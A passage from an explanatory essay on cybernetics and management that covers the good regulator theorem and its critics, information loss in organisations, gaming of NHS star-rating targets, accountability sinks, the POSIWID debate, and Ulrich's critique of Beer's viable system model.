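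### What the rota contains

The clinic's rota satisfies the theorem and is a model of demand in Conant and Ashby's sense. It even matches demand one for one, so anyone who sees three nurses on duty can infer that demand is high.

But the rota can't be used to predict anything, such as next week's demand or what would happen if the surgery down the road closed. Someone has to find out the day's demand before using it. If patients began to arrive with more complicated illnesses, ten per nurse might become too many, and nobody could tell that from the rota.

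A bad rota can also be a model in this sense. Suppose the clinic assigned three nurses on low days and one on high days. Its response would still be a fixed function of demand, but each nurse would have 3.3, 10 or 30 patients, depending on demand. The theorem shows that some of the best regulators follow a fixed function, but this is no reason to think that a regulator that follows one will be good.

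The function may even ignore the state. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the putter's angle. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator and satisfies the theorem, though its angle carries no information about where the hole is.

Conant and Ashby knew that "model" was hard to define. Their examples include a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a model of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains and a map of a subway, and they find no natural boundary between models and other things. They admit that one could assert almost anything, including their own title, and "then ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". They thought their chosen definition covered a case worth stating, and it does, but it also counts a three-line rota as a model, which few readers of the title would guess.

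Their standard of success is also odd. A clinic in which every patient waits exactly nine hours has an entropy of zero. That alone may not matter much, because in Ashby's scheme a separate controller sets the target. But suppose the clinic achieves short waits on four days out of five if it tries, and has nine-hour waits every day if it does nothing. Trying leaves about 0.72 bits of entropy and doing nothing leaves none, so by this measure doing nothing is better regulation.

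### Wentworth's repair

The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he had got stuck on the paper because it used basic notation in nonstandard ways and did not state its hypotheses and conclusion clearly, so he set out his own guess at its central idea. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, went further and argued that the paper's main claim is false if making a model has its usual meaning of reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them.

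Wentworth made two main objections. The first is that the definition of a model is too weak, since a regulator that merely copies the system's state as its output would count as a model. The second is that the proof assumes the regulator knows that state perfectly, but a clinic manager, for example, usually has to write the rota from indirect evidence such as the appointment book and the weather forecast.

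Wentworth therefore let the regulator observe some evidence, X, instead of S. The best response then depends only on P(S|X), the probability of each state given the evidence. If a cold Monday and a wet Friday imply the same probabilities of low, normal and high demand, a manager who avoids needless complexity in the rota will assign the same number of nurses on both days.

Wentworth proved this for regulators that maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcome, but was unsure whether it held for those that minimise entropy, where the best response to one observation can depend on the responses to others. It does hold for them. If a regulator chooses at random between two responses to the same evidence, its distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the two distributions it would get by always making one response or always making the other. If those two distributions differ, the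 mixture has a higher entropy than the weighted average of their entropies, so at least one of the fixed responses gives a lower entropy than choosing at random. If they are the same, choosing at random makes no difference. The same reasoning applies to two pieces of evidence that imply the same probabilities.

These results only concern behaviour. The manager acts as if someone had calculated the probabilities, but a long enough list of instructions could produce the same rota without any calculation.

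Wentworth added an information bottleneck to show when a regulator must really hold a model. The regulator first receives evidence X and can keep only a summary of it, M. Later it receives a second piece of information, Y, which determines what kind of decision it faces, and it must then act on M and Y alone.

For example, suppose the clinic manager studies the evidence on Friday and leaves a short note for whoever is in charge on Monday. One Friday, the evidence makes it certain that demand will be normal. On another, demand is certain to be either low or high, and both are equally likely. Two nurses might be the best choice in both cases. If Monday's manager only has to decide how many nurses to assign, the note can just say "two". But if they might also have to decide whether to keep an agency nurse on standby, the note must distinguish the two cases, because only the second calls for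 a standby nurse.

The general proof has two parts:

1. If two pieces of evidence imply the same probabilities, the best decisions are the same for both, so the shortest adequate summary does not distinguish them.
2. If they imply different probabilities, and there is at least one possible Y for which the best decisions differ, the summary must distinguish them.

So if every difference in the probabilities matters to some possible decision, the summary must encode exactly the probabilities P(S|X). This is a model in a recognisable sense, because it represents the state of the world and can serve purposes that nobody had chosen when the evidence arrived.

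The conclusion depends on four conditions. The regulator must make optimal decisions, its information must arrive in stages, it must keep as little of that information as possible, and the problems it could later face must be varied enough. The clinic's rota fails the last condition because it is used to answer only one question.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a related result, the internal model principle, which Wonham (2018) asserts for a very general class of systems. It applies to controllers that counter a disturbance by feedback. Once the error has fallen to zero, the controller receives no further correction, but the disturbance continues, so the controller must generate the cancelling signal itself. To counter a steady oscillation, for example, it needs an internal oscillator. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), the principle is a mainstay of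 robust controller design.

This is compatible with Ashby's point that regulation by error cannot be perfect. The controller makes errors while it adjusts, and it can later regulate without them only because the disturbance follows a regular pattern. Similarly, a toy shop that has run out of stock for a few Decembers can build the Christmas peak into its ordering calendar.

The principle requires more than the good regulator theorem does. The controller's states must correspond one to one with the states of the disturbance, and under perfect regulation each of its states must determine the next. Thobani argues that even these conditions are too weak. When a bicycle with suspension rides over bumps that gradually die away, the length of the spring mirrors the height of the ground, and the spring meets all the formal conditions. But nobody could use the spring to simulate the ground ahead,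 because it carries information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it.

Thobani proposes that a real model must also make predictions that some agent can use. The shop's calendar passes this test, since staff can read it in June and order for December. *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explainer, largely accepts a reader's complaint that the theorem assumes its own conclusion, but adds that the theorem's proponents think the assumptions hold naturally in working controllers. The principle is therefore much more useful to an engineer who can check those assumptions than to someone theorising about companies.

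### Models that an observer supplies

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the theorem that covers every successful regulator. It can do this because what counts as the regulator's model depends partly on how an observer interprets the regulator.

Their regulator and its environment each have states, and some combinations of the two count as good. The regulator succeeds if there is a set of good combinations that the pair never leaves once it has entered. For each of the regulator's states, an observer can list the environmental states that occur with it in that set, and treat the list as what the regulator "believes" about its environment.

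These attributed beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. After each action and sensor reading, the new list includes every environmental state still possible given the old list and the new information. If it left one out, the pair could move outside the set. Since every combination in the set is good, the regulator always "believes" that its goal is being met. The converse also holds, so a regulator succeeds exactly when it can be interpreted this way.

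Because the result is so general, the model may be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open and has only one internal state, so an observer can credit it with only one belief, which never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects has beliefs that change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues think many systems fall between these extremes, and they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must begin by building a model. Their own proof covers systems without randomness that change in discrete steps, and they say extending it to systems with randomness is not straightforward.

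Applied to companies, the good regulator theorem allows an observer to attribute beliefs about the market to any firm that reliably stays solvent, whatever its staff know. This includes a firm that owns the only bridge across a river, which can stay solvent while barely responding to its surroundings, as well as an airline that changes its fares every hour as seats sell. To tell the two apart, one has to look at how much the firm's internal state changes with its surroundings, which the theorem does not settle.

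### A more favourable reading

In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) treat the theorem as a starting point for designing AI. One of their examples is a driving simulation in which a world model, an AI system's compressed internal representation of its surroundings, guides the controls. They interpret good regulation as a close match between the states of the regulator and those of the system it regulates. A regulator with too few states misses distinctions, and one with far too many introduces ambiguity.

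They also add an observer, which is an internal model that supervises the loop between regulator and system and continually evaluates how well it works. JOPRO's *Royal Society Philosophical Transactions A* (2026), which announces the published version of the article, gives this observer a prominent place in the argument. The clinic has such an observer only when someone compares the nurses' workload with the target and asks whether the rota still makes sense.

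Alicea and colleagues concede that close matching has limits. They compare some disturbances to avalanches in a sandpile, which come in unpredictable bursts of very different sizes. A regulator that has mostly experienced quiet periods will fail when an avalanche arrives. They say that no fixed rule can prepare a cyclist for an emergency stop either.

Their article makes a reasonable case that regulators benefit from compressed models and from something that checks them. But it largely accepts the 1970 theorem as stated, and its simulations illustrate the proposal without showing that successful regulators must work this way. It supports building a model as a design choice, which was already the position before Conant and Ashby.

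### What managers can take from it

The 1970 paper's title still has more influence than the criticisms. Santa Fe Institute Press chose the paper for its *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*. In the same collection, Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* presents today's complex-systems research as a revival of Wiener's cybernetics. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that the theorem has anything to do with consciousness but grants "entirely" that it shows internal models to be necessary for regulation. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) is more sceptical, calling the theorem's premises "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

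In *A manifesto for model-based management*, Schwaninger and Pérez Ríos (2010) argue that faster change makes good models more necessary, contrary to the view that the world now changes too fast for models to help. They write that "we can prove it", citing Conant and Ashby. Some consultants who use Beer's viable system model say that a manager's ability to run an organisation depends on how good a model of it the manager has.

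The 1970 theorem does not support either claim. It describes a regulator's responses, whereas these writers use "model" to mean something a manager can think with, such as a set of assumptions or a computer simulation. It also compares only the best regulators with one another, so it cannot show that a slightly better model brings slightly better results. Its proof assumes that the probabilities of the different states stay constant. Conant and Ashby extend it to probabilities that change slowly, but not to the rapid change that Schwaninger and Pérez Ríos have in mind.

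The theorem of Virgo and colleagues does not help either, because its models can be as empty as the doorstop's. The internal model principle helps more, but only with disturbances that follow a regular pattern, which a company's worst problems seldom do.

Wentworth's version gives the management writers the most support. A storekeeper who makes the same decision every week can manage with a reorder rule. A board of directors needs more, because staff write its monthly briefing before anyone knows which questions will come up. A briefing that contains only a recommended action is useless for any other decision, so it should report how likely the various possibilities are, including those that don't affect the recommendation. The consultants' complaint about organisation charts is partly justified for the same reason, since a chart shows who reports to whom but not what the organisation does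 or how its parts coordinate.

Even this support is limited. Boards do not make optimal decisions. Companies can store data cheaply, so the main constraint is what people have time to read. The model could also be in files or spread among many staff, with no manager holding all of it. A manager who delegates well may need only a rough idea of what each branch faces.

Wentworth's summary also covers only the state of the world. The proof assumes that the regulator already responds to each state in the best way, as if it knew what every action would lead to. Managers deciding whether to merge two departments may have an accurate picture of both and still not know what the merger would do. A simulation, like the one Beer's team attempted for the Chilean economy, is meant to predict such effects, but no version of the theorem guarantees that its predictions will be right.

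## How information reaches decision-makers and what is lost

A manager can have plenty of responses and a sound rule for choosing among them, yet still fail because news of a problem arrives late, garbled or not at all. Ashby showed that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication, which is the largest number of bits it can carry in a given time.

This limit follows from the entropy version of the law of requisite variety, H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). The difference H(R) − H(R|D) is how much less uncertain the response becomes once someone knows the disturbance. In other words, it is the information that the response carries about the disturbance. Writing I for this quantity gives:

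H(E) ≥ H(D) − I

The response can depend on the disturbance only through a channel that connects the two, so I cannot be larger than that channel's capacity.

Suppose a branch faces one of eight equally likely conditions, which take 3 bits to distinguish, and head office has a different instruction for each. If the branch reports only "good" or "bad", it sends at most 1 bit, and head office can use only two of its eight instructions. At least 2 bits of variation then remain in the results, provided that the same instruction never gives the same result in two conditions. If 11 per cent of the reports are wrong at random, each carries only about half a bit.

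Touchette and Lloyd prove a more general limit in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. Each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without any information.

### The general's signallers

The limit does not always matter. In one of Ashby's exercises, an insect faces ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any second, so it needs 10 bits a second. Its optic nerve has a hundred fibres, each carrying 20 bits a second, so the nerve can carry 200 times as much as the insect needs.

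The general from the earlier exercise, whose enemy has a variety of ten million bits a day, is much worse off. His intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for 8 hours in a code that carries 2 bits a letter:

10 × 60 × 480 × 2 = 576,000 bits a day

This is about one-seventeenth of what he would need for complete regulation. His orders can carry only 360,000 bits a day, which limits him even more. Hiring more signallers would tell him more about the enemy but would not let him respond to more of what the enemy does. A company that adds reports without giving managers more time to act on them has the same problem.

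Real generals win battles with far less information than this, partly because most of the enemy's variety makes no difference to them. Whether a platoon passes to the left or the right of a barn seldom affects the result. In another of Ashby's exercises, a source of noise produces 5 bits a second, but only 2 of them would reach the outcome if the regulator did nothing, so the regulator needs a channel of only 2 bits a second. If 95 per cent of the enemy's variety were harmless in this way, the general's signallers could carry the remaining 500,000 bits, but his orders could not.

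Like the dictator's officials, the general's subordinates act on information that never passes through him. Ashby imagines twenty men who must keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They cannot adjust the controls in every room, but they may manage the task by maintaining an air-conditioner in each. Each air-conditioner responds directly to the air in its room, so the men don't need to know the temperature. Similarly, a divisional commander who sees tanks approaching can move his guns without the general needing to know about the tanks. But the general still has to find out whether his commanders are doing their jobs, and that information must come through the signallers.

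### What happens on the way up

In a large organisation, information usually passes through several people before it reaches someone with the authority to act. Each of them can leave out a distinction, and nobody higher up can recover it from the report alone.

Information is first lost when someone decides what to measure. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, borrow a distinction between "dials", which give readings that managers can act on, and "tin openers", which only show that someone should investigate. A surgeon's death rate is usually a tin opener, because a high figure may mean poor surgery, sicker patients or bad luck. When death rates are about 2 per cent, one extra death changes a surgeon's annual figure sharply. Other important parts of the work produce no usable data.

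A measure can also be accurate without showing whether the purpose was achieved. *Take aim at NHS targets* cites the National Audit Office's example of councils that met their quota for collecting waste paper but could not recycle it.

Summaries lose more information. Suppose nine depots in a region deliver 98 per cent of orders on time and a tenth delivers only 40 per cent. The average across the depots is 92.2 per cent, about the same as if every depot delivered 92 per cent on time. A manager who sees only the average cannot tell whether one depot needs a visit or the whole region may need a new timetable.

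Each level also adds delay. If four levels spend a week each on their reports, the board reads about month-old events and may order a correction that a depot has already made. De Raadt therefore designs his information filters according to how quickly the organisation can respond, as well as the kinds of uncertainty it faces.

Finally, people distort figures when their superiors judge them by those figures. Random errors tend to cancel out when someone adds up many reports, but if every depot manager exaggerates, the total is exaggerated too. In the classic case, Soviet planners based each year's targets on the previous year's output, so managers had a reason to hide what their factories could do. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that a wise director fulfils the plan "105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". As a result, the planners didn't know how much the factories could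 produce, which they needed to know to set the next plan. The officials who supervised the factories didn't correct the distortion, because their own success depended on the same figures.

### Deutsch's government as a steering system

In *The Nerves of Government*, Karl Deutsch applied cybernetics to the state. He proposed that political scientists study government less as a matter of power and more as a matter of steering, which depends on communication. Deutsch had become a good friend of Wiener while teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Taylor and Russett's *Karl W. Deutsch* (2020).

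Deutsch described a government's chances of reaching a moving target with four quantities. Take a housing ministry that tries to keep the number of homes in line with the number of households:

- Load is how far and how fast the target moves, here the rate at which the number of households changes.
- Lag is the time between receiving news and completing the response, here the years between a census and finished houses.
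- Gain is the size of the response to a given error, here how many extra homes the ministry orders for each thousand that are missing.
- Lead is how far ahead the ministry can accurately predict the number of households.

A ministry is less likely to succeed when its circumstances change more or faster (load) or when it takes longer to respond (lag), and more likely to succeed when it can predict changes further ahead (lead). Making larger corrections (gain) helps up to a point, beyond which the ministry overshoots, as the rudder does in Wiener's example.

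Deutsch also held that a society needs three flows of information to steer itself: about the outside world, about its own past, and about itself and its parts. Memory supplies material for new policies as well as old routines. In a speech that Taylor and Russett reproduce, he argued that memory cannot use what nobody has experienced, and that people must take old combinations apart before they can make new ones. *An Analysis of Congressional Process* (Powell, 1985) calls this ability to invent new policies for new conditions the "creative intelligence function" in Deutsch's theory. *Learning Capacity and Creativity in Politics* (Deutsch, 1966) includes the historical example of Athens, which responded to a growing population on poor soil by turning to olive oil and long-distance trade.

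A government can lose institutional memory even if it keeps all its files. Kattel's *How Do Governments Learn?* gives the example of a state that hires consultants to do its analysis. The state gets the analysis, but its own officials don't learn how to do the next one. Kattel takes this idea from the researcher Rosie Collington, who calls it adaptation decay.

Deutsch fairly described his book as an interim report on the way to a theory of politics. The four quantities are worth asking about when studying a ministry, and officials can often measure lag. But a prediction would need figures for all four, and load and gain are hard to measure when a government pursues many aims at once. More than twenty years after the book came out, Powell tried to turn the ideas into a computer model of the US Congress and described the paper as an initial effort.

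### Targets in the English health service

In 2001 the British government began trying to steer England's National Health Service (NHS) by publishing annual ratings of zero to three stars for hospital trusts, the bodies that run hospitals. By the middle of the decade the system covered about 600 NHS organisations of several kinds. Each rating summarised performance on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which counted as key. Managers with poor results risked public shame and dismissal. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror" and describe it as a form of homeostatic control, in which the government specified the results it wanted, monitored them, and attached consequences to them.

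The reported results improved. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments. By April to June 2004, only 5.3 per cent did, although more people were using the departments. Since 1996, ambulance trusts had been supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. Once this became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst trust reached nearly 70 per cent.

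Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had health services similar to England's but no star ratings. In March 2003, virtually no patients on English waiting lists had waited more than a year for admission to hospital, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. Other policy differences may explain part of the gap, but England's reported waiting times fell while those in the other three countries did not generally improve.

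However, most of the English figures came from the organisations that the government was rating, and nobody audited them systematically. Bevan and Hood had to piece together evidence of gaming from separate inquiries:

- Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In records of this kind, the number of responses jumped at eight minutes and dropped sharply just after it.
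- Trusts also disagreed about which calls were life-threatening. The share of emergency calls that they put in this category ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent.
- Some emergency departments kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Doctors reported that hospitals had drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period when the government measured performance.
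- Nine trusts had inappropriately altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002, auditors found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

The worst harm occurred in work that the targets did not cover. One large hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Its clinical incident records included 25 patients who lost their sight over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. This harm did not count towards the target, so a star rating could not reveal it. A star rating has only four possible values, so it carries at most 2 bits of information about a whole trust. Bevan and Hood also cite a study that found no relationship between star ratings and the quality of adult critical care.

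They conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine. Patient surveys give a rough idea for emergency departments, because hospitals could not edit the answers. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours there rose from 69 per cent in 2002–03 to 77 per cent in 2004–05, while the official figure rose from 77 per cent in 2002 to 96 per cent in 2004–05. The surveys suggest a real gain, but less than half as large as the official one. The writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted in LSE's account of Bevan's research, later had "no doubt" that the approach worked in England, in the sense that waiting times fell sharply and steadily. That could be true even if there was a good deal of gaming and patients whose care no target covered were harmed.

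The case shows why a clear report can still be ambiguous. When a trust reported that it had met a target, the government could not tell whether all was well, whether other work had suffered, whether staff had met the target without serving its purpose, or whether the data were false. Publishing the targets in detail made this worse, because managers knew exactly what to manipulate.

Bevan and Hood suggest keeping some uncertainty about what monitors will check, as with speed cameras that may or may not be switched on. They also want independent audits of the data and more visits. Inspectors of nursing homes in the United States and Australia nearly always get a useful tip-off from a staff member during a visit, which can concern something nobody had thought to measure. Beer's viable system model includes a channel for such direct checks, called System 3*, and an alarm, called the algedonic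 signal, that goes directly to the top of the organisation.

Better statistics would not be enough, because people who know how they are monitored can avoid detection. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical method tested on old records after his conviction would have identified him in 1988 if it had been in use then. But Shipman seemed able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, so Bevan and Hood expect that, if he had known the method's threshold, he would have kept the number of deaths below it.

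### Accountability sinks

In the health service, the information that reached the government was often misleading. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies is more concerned with information that never reaches anyone who can use it. He calls an arrangement that causes this an accountability sink. *Accountability sinks*, an online essay about the book, quotes a passage saying that a sink has to prevent the feedback of the person affected by a decision from influencing how the system operates.

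The essay's example is a hotel company whose executive cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest arrives to find that the room is not ready. The clerk understands the complaint and can offer a voucher, but cannot provide a room or tell the executive what the cut has done. The channel from the guest to the decision therefore has a capacity of zero. There would be no sink if the company counted such complaints and the executive reviewed staffing when the number rose, even though the clerk would have no more authority than before.

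Davies argues largely from cases. The Irish Times (2025) lists airline travel, Fox News's reporting of voter fraud, and the shredding of squirrels at Schiphol airport. In 1999, on the orders of a government ministry, the airline KLM destroyed 440 squirrels that had arrived there without the right papers. The officials who made the rule did not have to watch the staff carry it out.

These cases show that sinks exist and how they work, but because Davies chose cases that had gone wrong, they don't show how common sinks are or whether organisations with fewer of them make better decisions. A fairer test would compare similar organisations, or study one before and after it let complaints reach the people who set its policies.

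The reader's review *Large Systems as AI* reports that, on Davies's account, organisations need some sinks to operate. An examiner who could change a mark for any student who complained would spend the summer hearing complaints, and the most persistent students would gain at the expense of the rest. A fixed rule protects the examiner from this pressure, but it becomes dangerous when reports of its bad results cannot reach anyone else.

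The idea could also give guilty people an excuse. The Irish Times raises this possibility but interprets the book as an indictment of how people organise and manage such systems. That interpretation is sound, since somebody decided that the hotel clerk should have no one to call. Some executives may even prefer not to hear what the clerk would report.

In the Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback*, the political scientist Margaret Levi welcomes Davies's use of cybernetics but thinks it neglects power. She gives the example of the Colorado River, whose water the American states of the region divided among themselves in a 1922 compact. The authorities that managed the river served powerful farmers and cities and ignored Mexico, weaker states, small farmers and indigenous peoples, even as scientific evidence of the damage accumulated. Levi attributes this to politics and thinks better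 communication would have changed little.

Deutsch had allowed for this possibility when he described power, in a narrow sense, as not having to learn. Davies's definition of an "accountability sink" covers the Colorado too, because feedback from small farmers had no effect on the system, but then the term names the result without explaining it. A case in which someone opens the blocked channel would separate the two explanations. If the hotel executive hears about the unready rooms and hires more cleaners, the problem was communication, but if the executive does nothing, it was something else, such as a bonus that depends on the accounts.

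Levi also points out that managers receive conflicting feedback and need some way to choose between its sources. If a farmer in the Colorado basin wanted more water and a downstream city wanted the same water, a perfect channel would carry both demands but would not determine who should get it.

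## Who sets the goals, and whether an organisation has any

The theory of regulators does not determine whether Levi's farmer or city should get the water. This problem does not arise with a thermostat, because whoever turns the dial sets its target. Ashby gave every regulator a separate controller, C, to set its target, but it is hard to say who or what C is in a company or a state. The law that set the body up may supply the goal. Some writers instead infer the goal from what the organisation does, others see it as a bargain among groups with different aims, and others deny that there is a common goal.

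### What the law says

For some public bodies, the law is a good source of goals. British law requires the Bank of England to maintain price stability, and the government decides what that means. In 2003 it set the inflation target at 2 per cent a year. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point in either direction, the governor has to explain why in a public letter. Like a water bath, the Bank has a named variable, known limits and someone outside who sets them.

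Company charters usually contain much less. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, lets a company state its purpose as "any lawful act or activity". This rules out crime but does not specify a quantity for the company to hold steady. British law requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, and to have regard to employees, suppliers and the environment. This sets a direction but no limits, so directors still have to decide how much profit to give up for cleaner air.

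Even a clear official purpose may not guide what an organisation does. The English hospital that delayed follow-up eye appointments existed to treat patients, but it acted to protect its figure for new appointments.

### The purpose of a system is what it does

Beer proposed judging a system's purpose by its behaviour and ignoring its official purpose. He wrote in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) that "the purpose of a system is what it does". In a lecture published as *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002), he recommended this as a better starting point than "the familiar attributions of good intention". He also held that there is no point in claiming a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do.

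One of Beer's examples was a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that other things went wrong with his car before the garage could finish the first repair. He guessed that for the company this was a system for tying up less money in stock, while for him it was a system for not supplying spare parts. He thought neither description was the one true purpose. In a passage that Quality Digest quotes, he wrote that a good observer "will impute the purpose of the system from its actions", and two observers may impute different ones.

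In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the phrase on Astral Codex Ten, in a post called *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*. Taken literally, the phrase implies that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients, and that New York's buses exist to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. He argued that the hospital tries to cure everyone but cancer is hard to cure, and that the emissions are a side effect. He also complained that people mostly use the phrase to accuse somebody of intending whatever effect they like least.

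Aashish Reddy defended the phrase in *Come On Scott Alexander* (2025). Reddy thinks it is useful when an organisation's incentives, rather than the difficulty of its task, explain the result. A civil service that rewards caution will be slow whatever its leaders say about innovation, and it could speed up by changing what it rewards. Reddy also asks whose intentions should count if behaviour does not, since founders, current leaders and staff often want different things. His model case is the thermostat, whose purpose is clear because it responds to deviations from a target.

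Alexander had already argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* ("the purpose of a system is what it does") that a claim about purpose should yield correct predictions. If a cancer hospital wants to cure as many patients as possible, it will adopt a cheap policy that raises its cure rate. If its purpose were to cure exactly 66 per cent, it would respond to a forecast of 70 per cent by trying to lower the rate, perhaps by getting a good doctor to start drinking again, which no hospital would do.

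Alexander's test and Reddy's thermostat both identify what a system defends. A water bath uses electricity to keep its water warm. Its thermostat corrects any fall in temperature, but if someone insulates the tank so that it uses less electricity, nothing acts to restore the old consumption. The temperature is therefore the goal and the consumption is a side effect. Similarly, a bus company that bought electric buses would not look for ways to restore its emissions. Beer's dictum is sound if it means that a system's goal is whatever the system acts to restore after a disturbance, but his wording is too broad because it also covers side effects.

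His remark about constant failure is harder to defend. Alexander's counterexample is Iran's intelligence service, which has repeatedly failed to keep Israel from infiltrating the country's nuclear programme. Observers can still predict much of what the service does, such as interviewing security staff to find spies, by assuming that it is trying to stop the infiltration. If observers could credit organisations only with goals they achieved, no organisation could be a bad regulator, so calling one a good regulator would mean nothing.

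Another case from the same dispute is a problem for both sides. One commenter, Leah Libresco Sargeant, proposed asking whether a system would drop a bad effect if it could keep the good one. Alexander wondered how this would work for a charity that could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive. The board and the donors might agree to the change while the chief executive refused. Whether the charity made the change would then depend on who won the argument.

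### A truce among coalitions

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March argued that all firms are like this. On their account, only individuals have goals, and a firm is a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who bargain over what it will do. Some members accept money, while others want a commitment about policy, such as a promise to keep the research department open. Budgets and job descriptions record past bargains, so the members don't have to renegotiate everything each year.

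The bargaining produces demands that may conflict. Cyert and March expected a typical manufacturer to have separate goals for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. Its sales staff may want a full warehouse so that they never turn a customer away, while its accountants want an empty one. The firm can function despite these conflicts because each department handles its own part of the problem and each goal requires only an acceptable result, not the best possible one. Managers also attend to different goals at different times. They may order more stock in spring after complaints about shortages, then cut it in autumn after complaints about storage costs. Spare resources, which Cyert and March called organisational slack, make it easier to satisfy several groups at once.

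Acceptable levels are much like Ashby's limits on essential variables, so a coalition can fit his scheme. But an animal's body fixes its limits, whereas a firm's limits shift as groups gain or lose bargaining power. If a firm's accident rate rises after its trade union collapses, the firm may have failed to regulate accidents, or it may have stopped trying because nobody with power still insisted on it.

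This flexibility also makes the theory easy to abuse. Whatever happens, an analyst can claim that the group who wanted something else must have lost. Cyert and March tested part of their theory with a computer model, which predicted about 95 per cent of a sample of a department store's ordinary prices to the penny. That is strong evidence that simple rules guided the store's pricing, but it hardly bears on whether its goals came from bargaining. A better test of the bargaining claim would use demands written down in advance. Loan agreements, for example, often cap a firm's debt as a multiple of its earnings, and union contracts may set minimum staffing levels.

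### Law, economy and politics as separate systems

Members of a coalition can bargain because each understands roughly what the others want. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought that the main parts of modern society lack even that understanding. In his theory, law, the economy and politics are closed systems of communication, and each sorts events by its own distinction: legal or illegal in law, paying or not paying in the economy, and being in or out of office in politics. Pollution from a factory therefore matters in law as a possible offence, in the economy as a cost and in politics as a threat to somebody's majority. Because no system represents society as a whole and each can steer only itself, nobody can set a goal for society and steer towards it, as Deutsch hoped governments could.

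The legal scholar Gunther Teubner applied this to legislation in his 1987 essay *Juridification*, which described a "regulatory trilemma". A law that tries to change how another part of society works may have no effect on it, may damage it, or may damage the legal system. A factory might treat pollution fines as a business expense. It might have to comply with so many detailed rules that its engineers have no time to improve the plant. Or judges might stretch the rules to suit each policy aim until nobody could tell what the law required. Teubner preferred "reflexive law", which sets up procedures, such as works councils or disclosure duties, that lead organisations to regulate themselves.

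The trilemma describes some familiar failures, but it does not show that steering from outside is impossible. A thermostat also responds only according to its own mechanism, which is why turning its dial works. A high enough pollution tax adds to a firm's costs, and its managers can respond by polluting less without sharing the government's reasons. Steering the firm this way depends on whether the government can predict their response.

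Luhmann's theory also challenges the idea that a society has goals more than the idea that a company does. He treated organisations as a further kind of system, made up of decisions. A board that votes to install filters on its company's chimneys, for example, has to weigh legal advice, cost and publicity in a single decision. In *In Defence of Pure Cybernetics* (2019), the cybernetician Bernard Scott calls Luhmann's scheme "unnecessarily complicated" and says it lacks a satisfactory model of how people make meaning. Luhmann's scheme offers much less to measure than Ashby's table does.

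### Ulrich's criticism

The Swiss systems thinker Werner Ulrich argued in 1981 that cybernetics has no means of judging whether an organisation's goal is a good one. His paper, *A Critique of Pure Cybernetic Reason*, was about Beer's work for the Chilean government. Thomas (2006) quotes it at length before replying in *Is the Viable System Model of Organization Inimical to the Concept of Human Freedom?*

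Ulrich starts from Immanuel Kant's distinction between theoretical reason, which explains what is, and practical reason, which guides decisions about what ought to be. He places Beer's model on the theoretical side. The model can help a manager judge whether a reporting line or a level of stock serves a given end, but not whether the end is right, so a smuggling ring and a hospital could both be well organised by its standards.

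Ulrich defines intrinsic control as a system's ability to keep itself stable without an outside controller, and intrinsic motivation as "internal autonomy and responsibility for choice". An air-conditioned building has only intrinsic control, while a workers' cooperative that debates what to produce has both. The ideal of viability, according to Ulrich, is "one of intrinsic control, but extrinsic motivation". People in a viable system may have considerable freedom in how they reach a goal, but the model does not cover where the goal came from or help them choose another. It therefore treats people who have purposes of their own as components, whose behaviour matters because it keeps the whole stable or threatens to upset it. Ulrich wanted people throughout an organisation to be able to work out purposes, debate them openly and critically examine the values hidden in every plan.

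Ulrich applied this to Chile, where he thought the purpose built into Beer's system was efficient production. The system might make workers more effective, but only as "better tools of industrial production". He accepted that the government's aim was democratic socialism, but judged the system to be closer to "managerial fascism".

Other critics had similar fears. John Adams wrote in 1973 that the model worked the same way for a slave and his master, and Patrick Rivett asked, "Who controls the controller?" Beer had invited this criticism by writing that liberty "must be a computable function of effectiveness" once a system's objectives are known. Someone must choose the objectives before that calculation can start, and Adams complained that Beer and Allende hardly seemed to expect anyone to dispute them.

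### Replies to Ulrich

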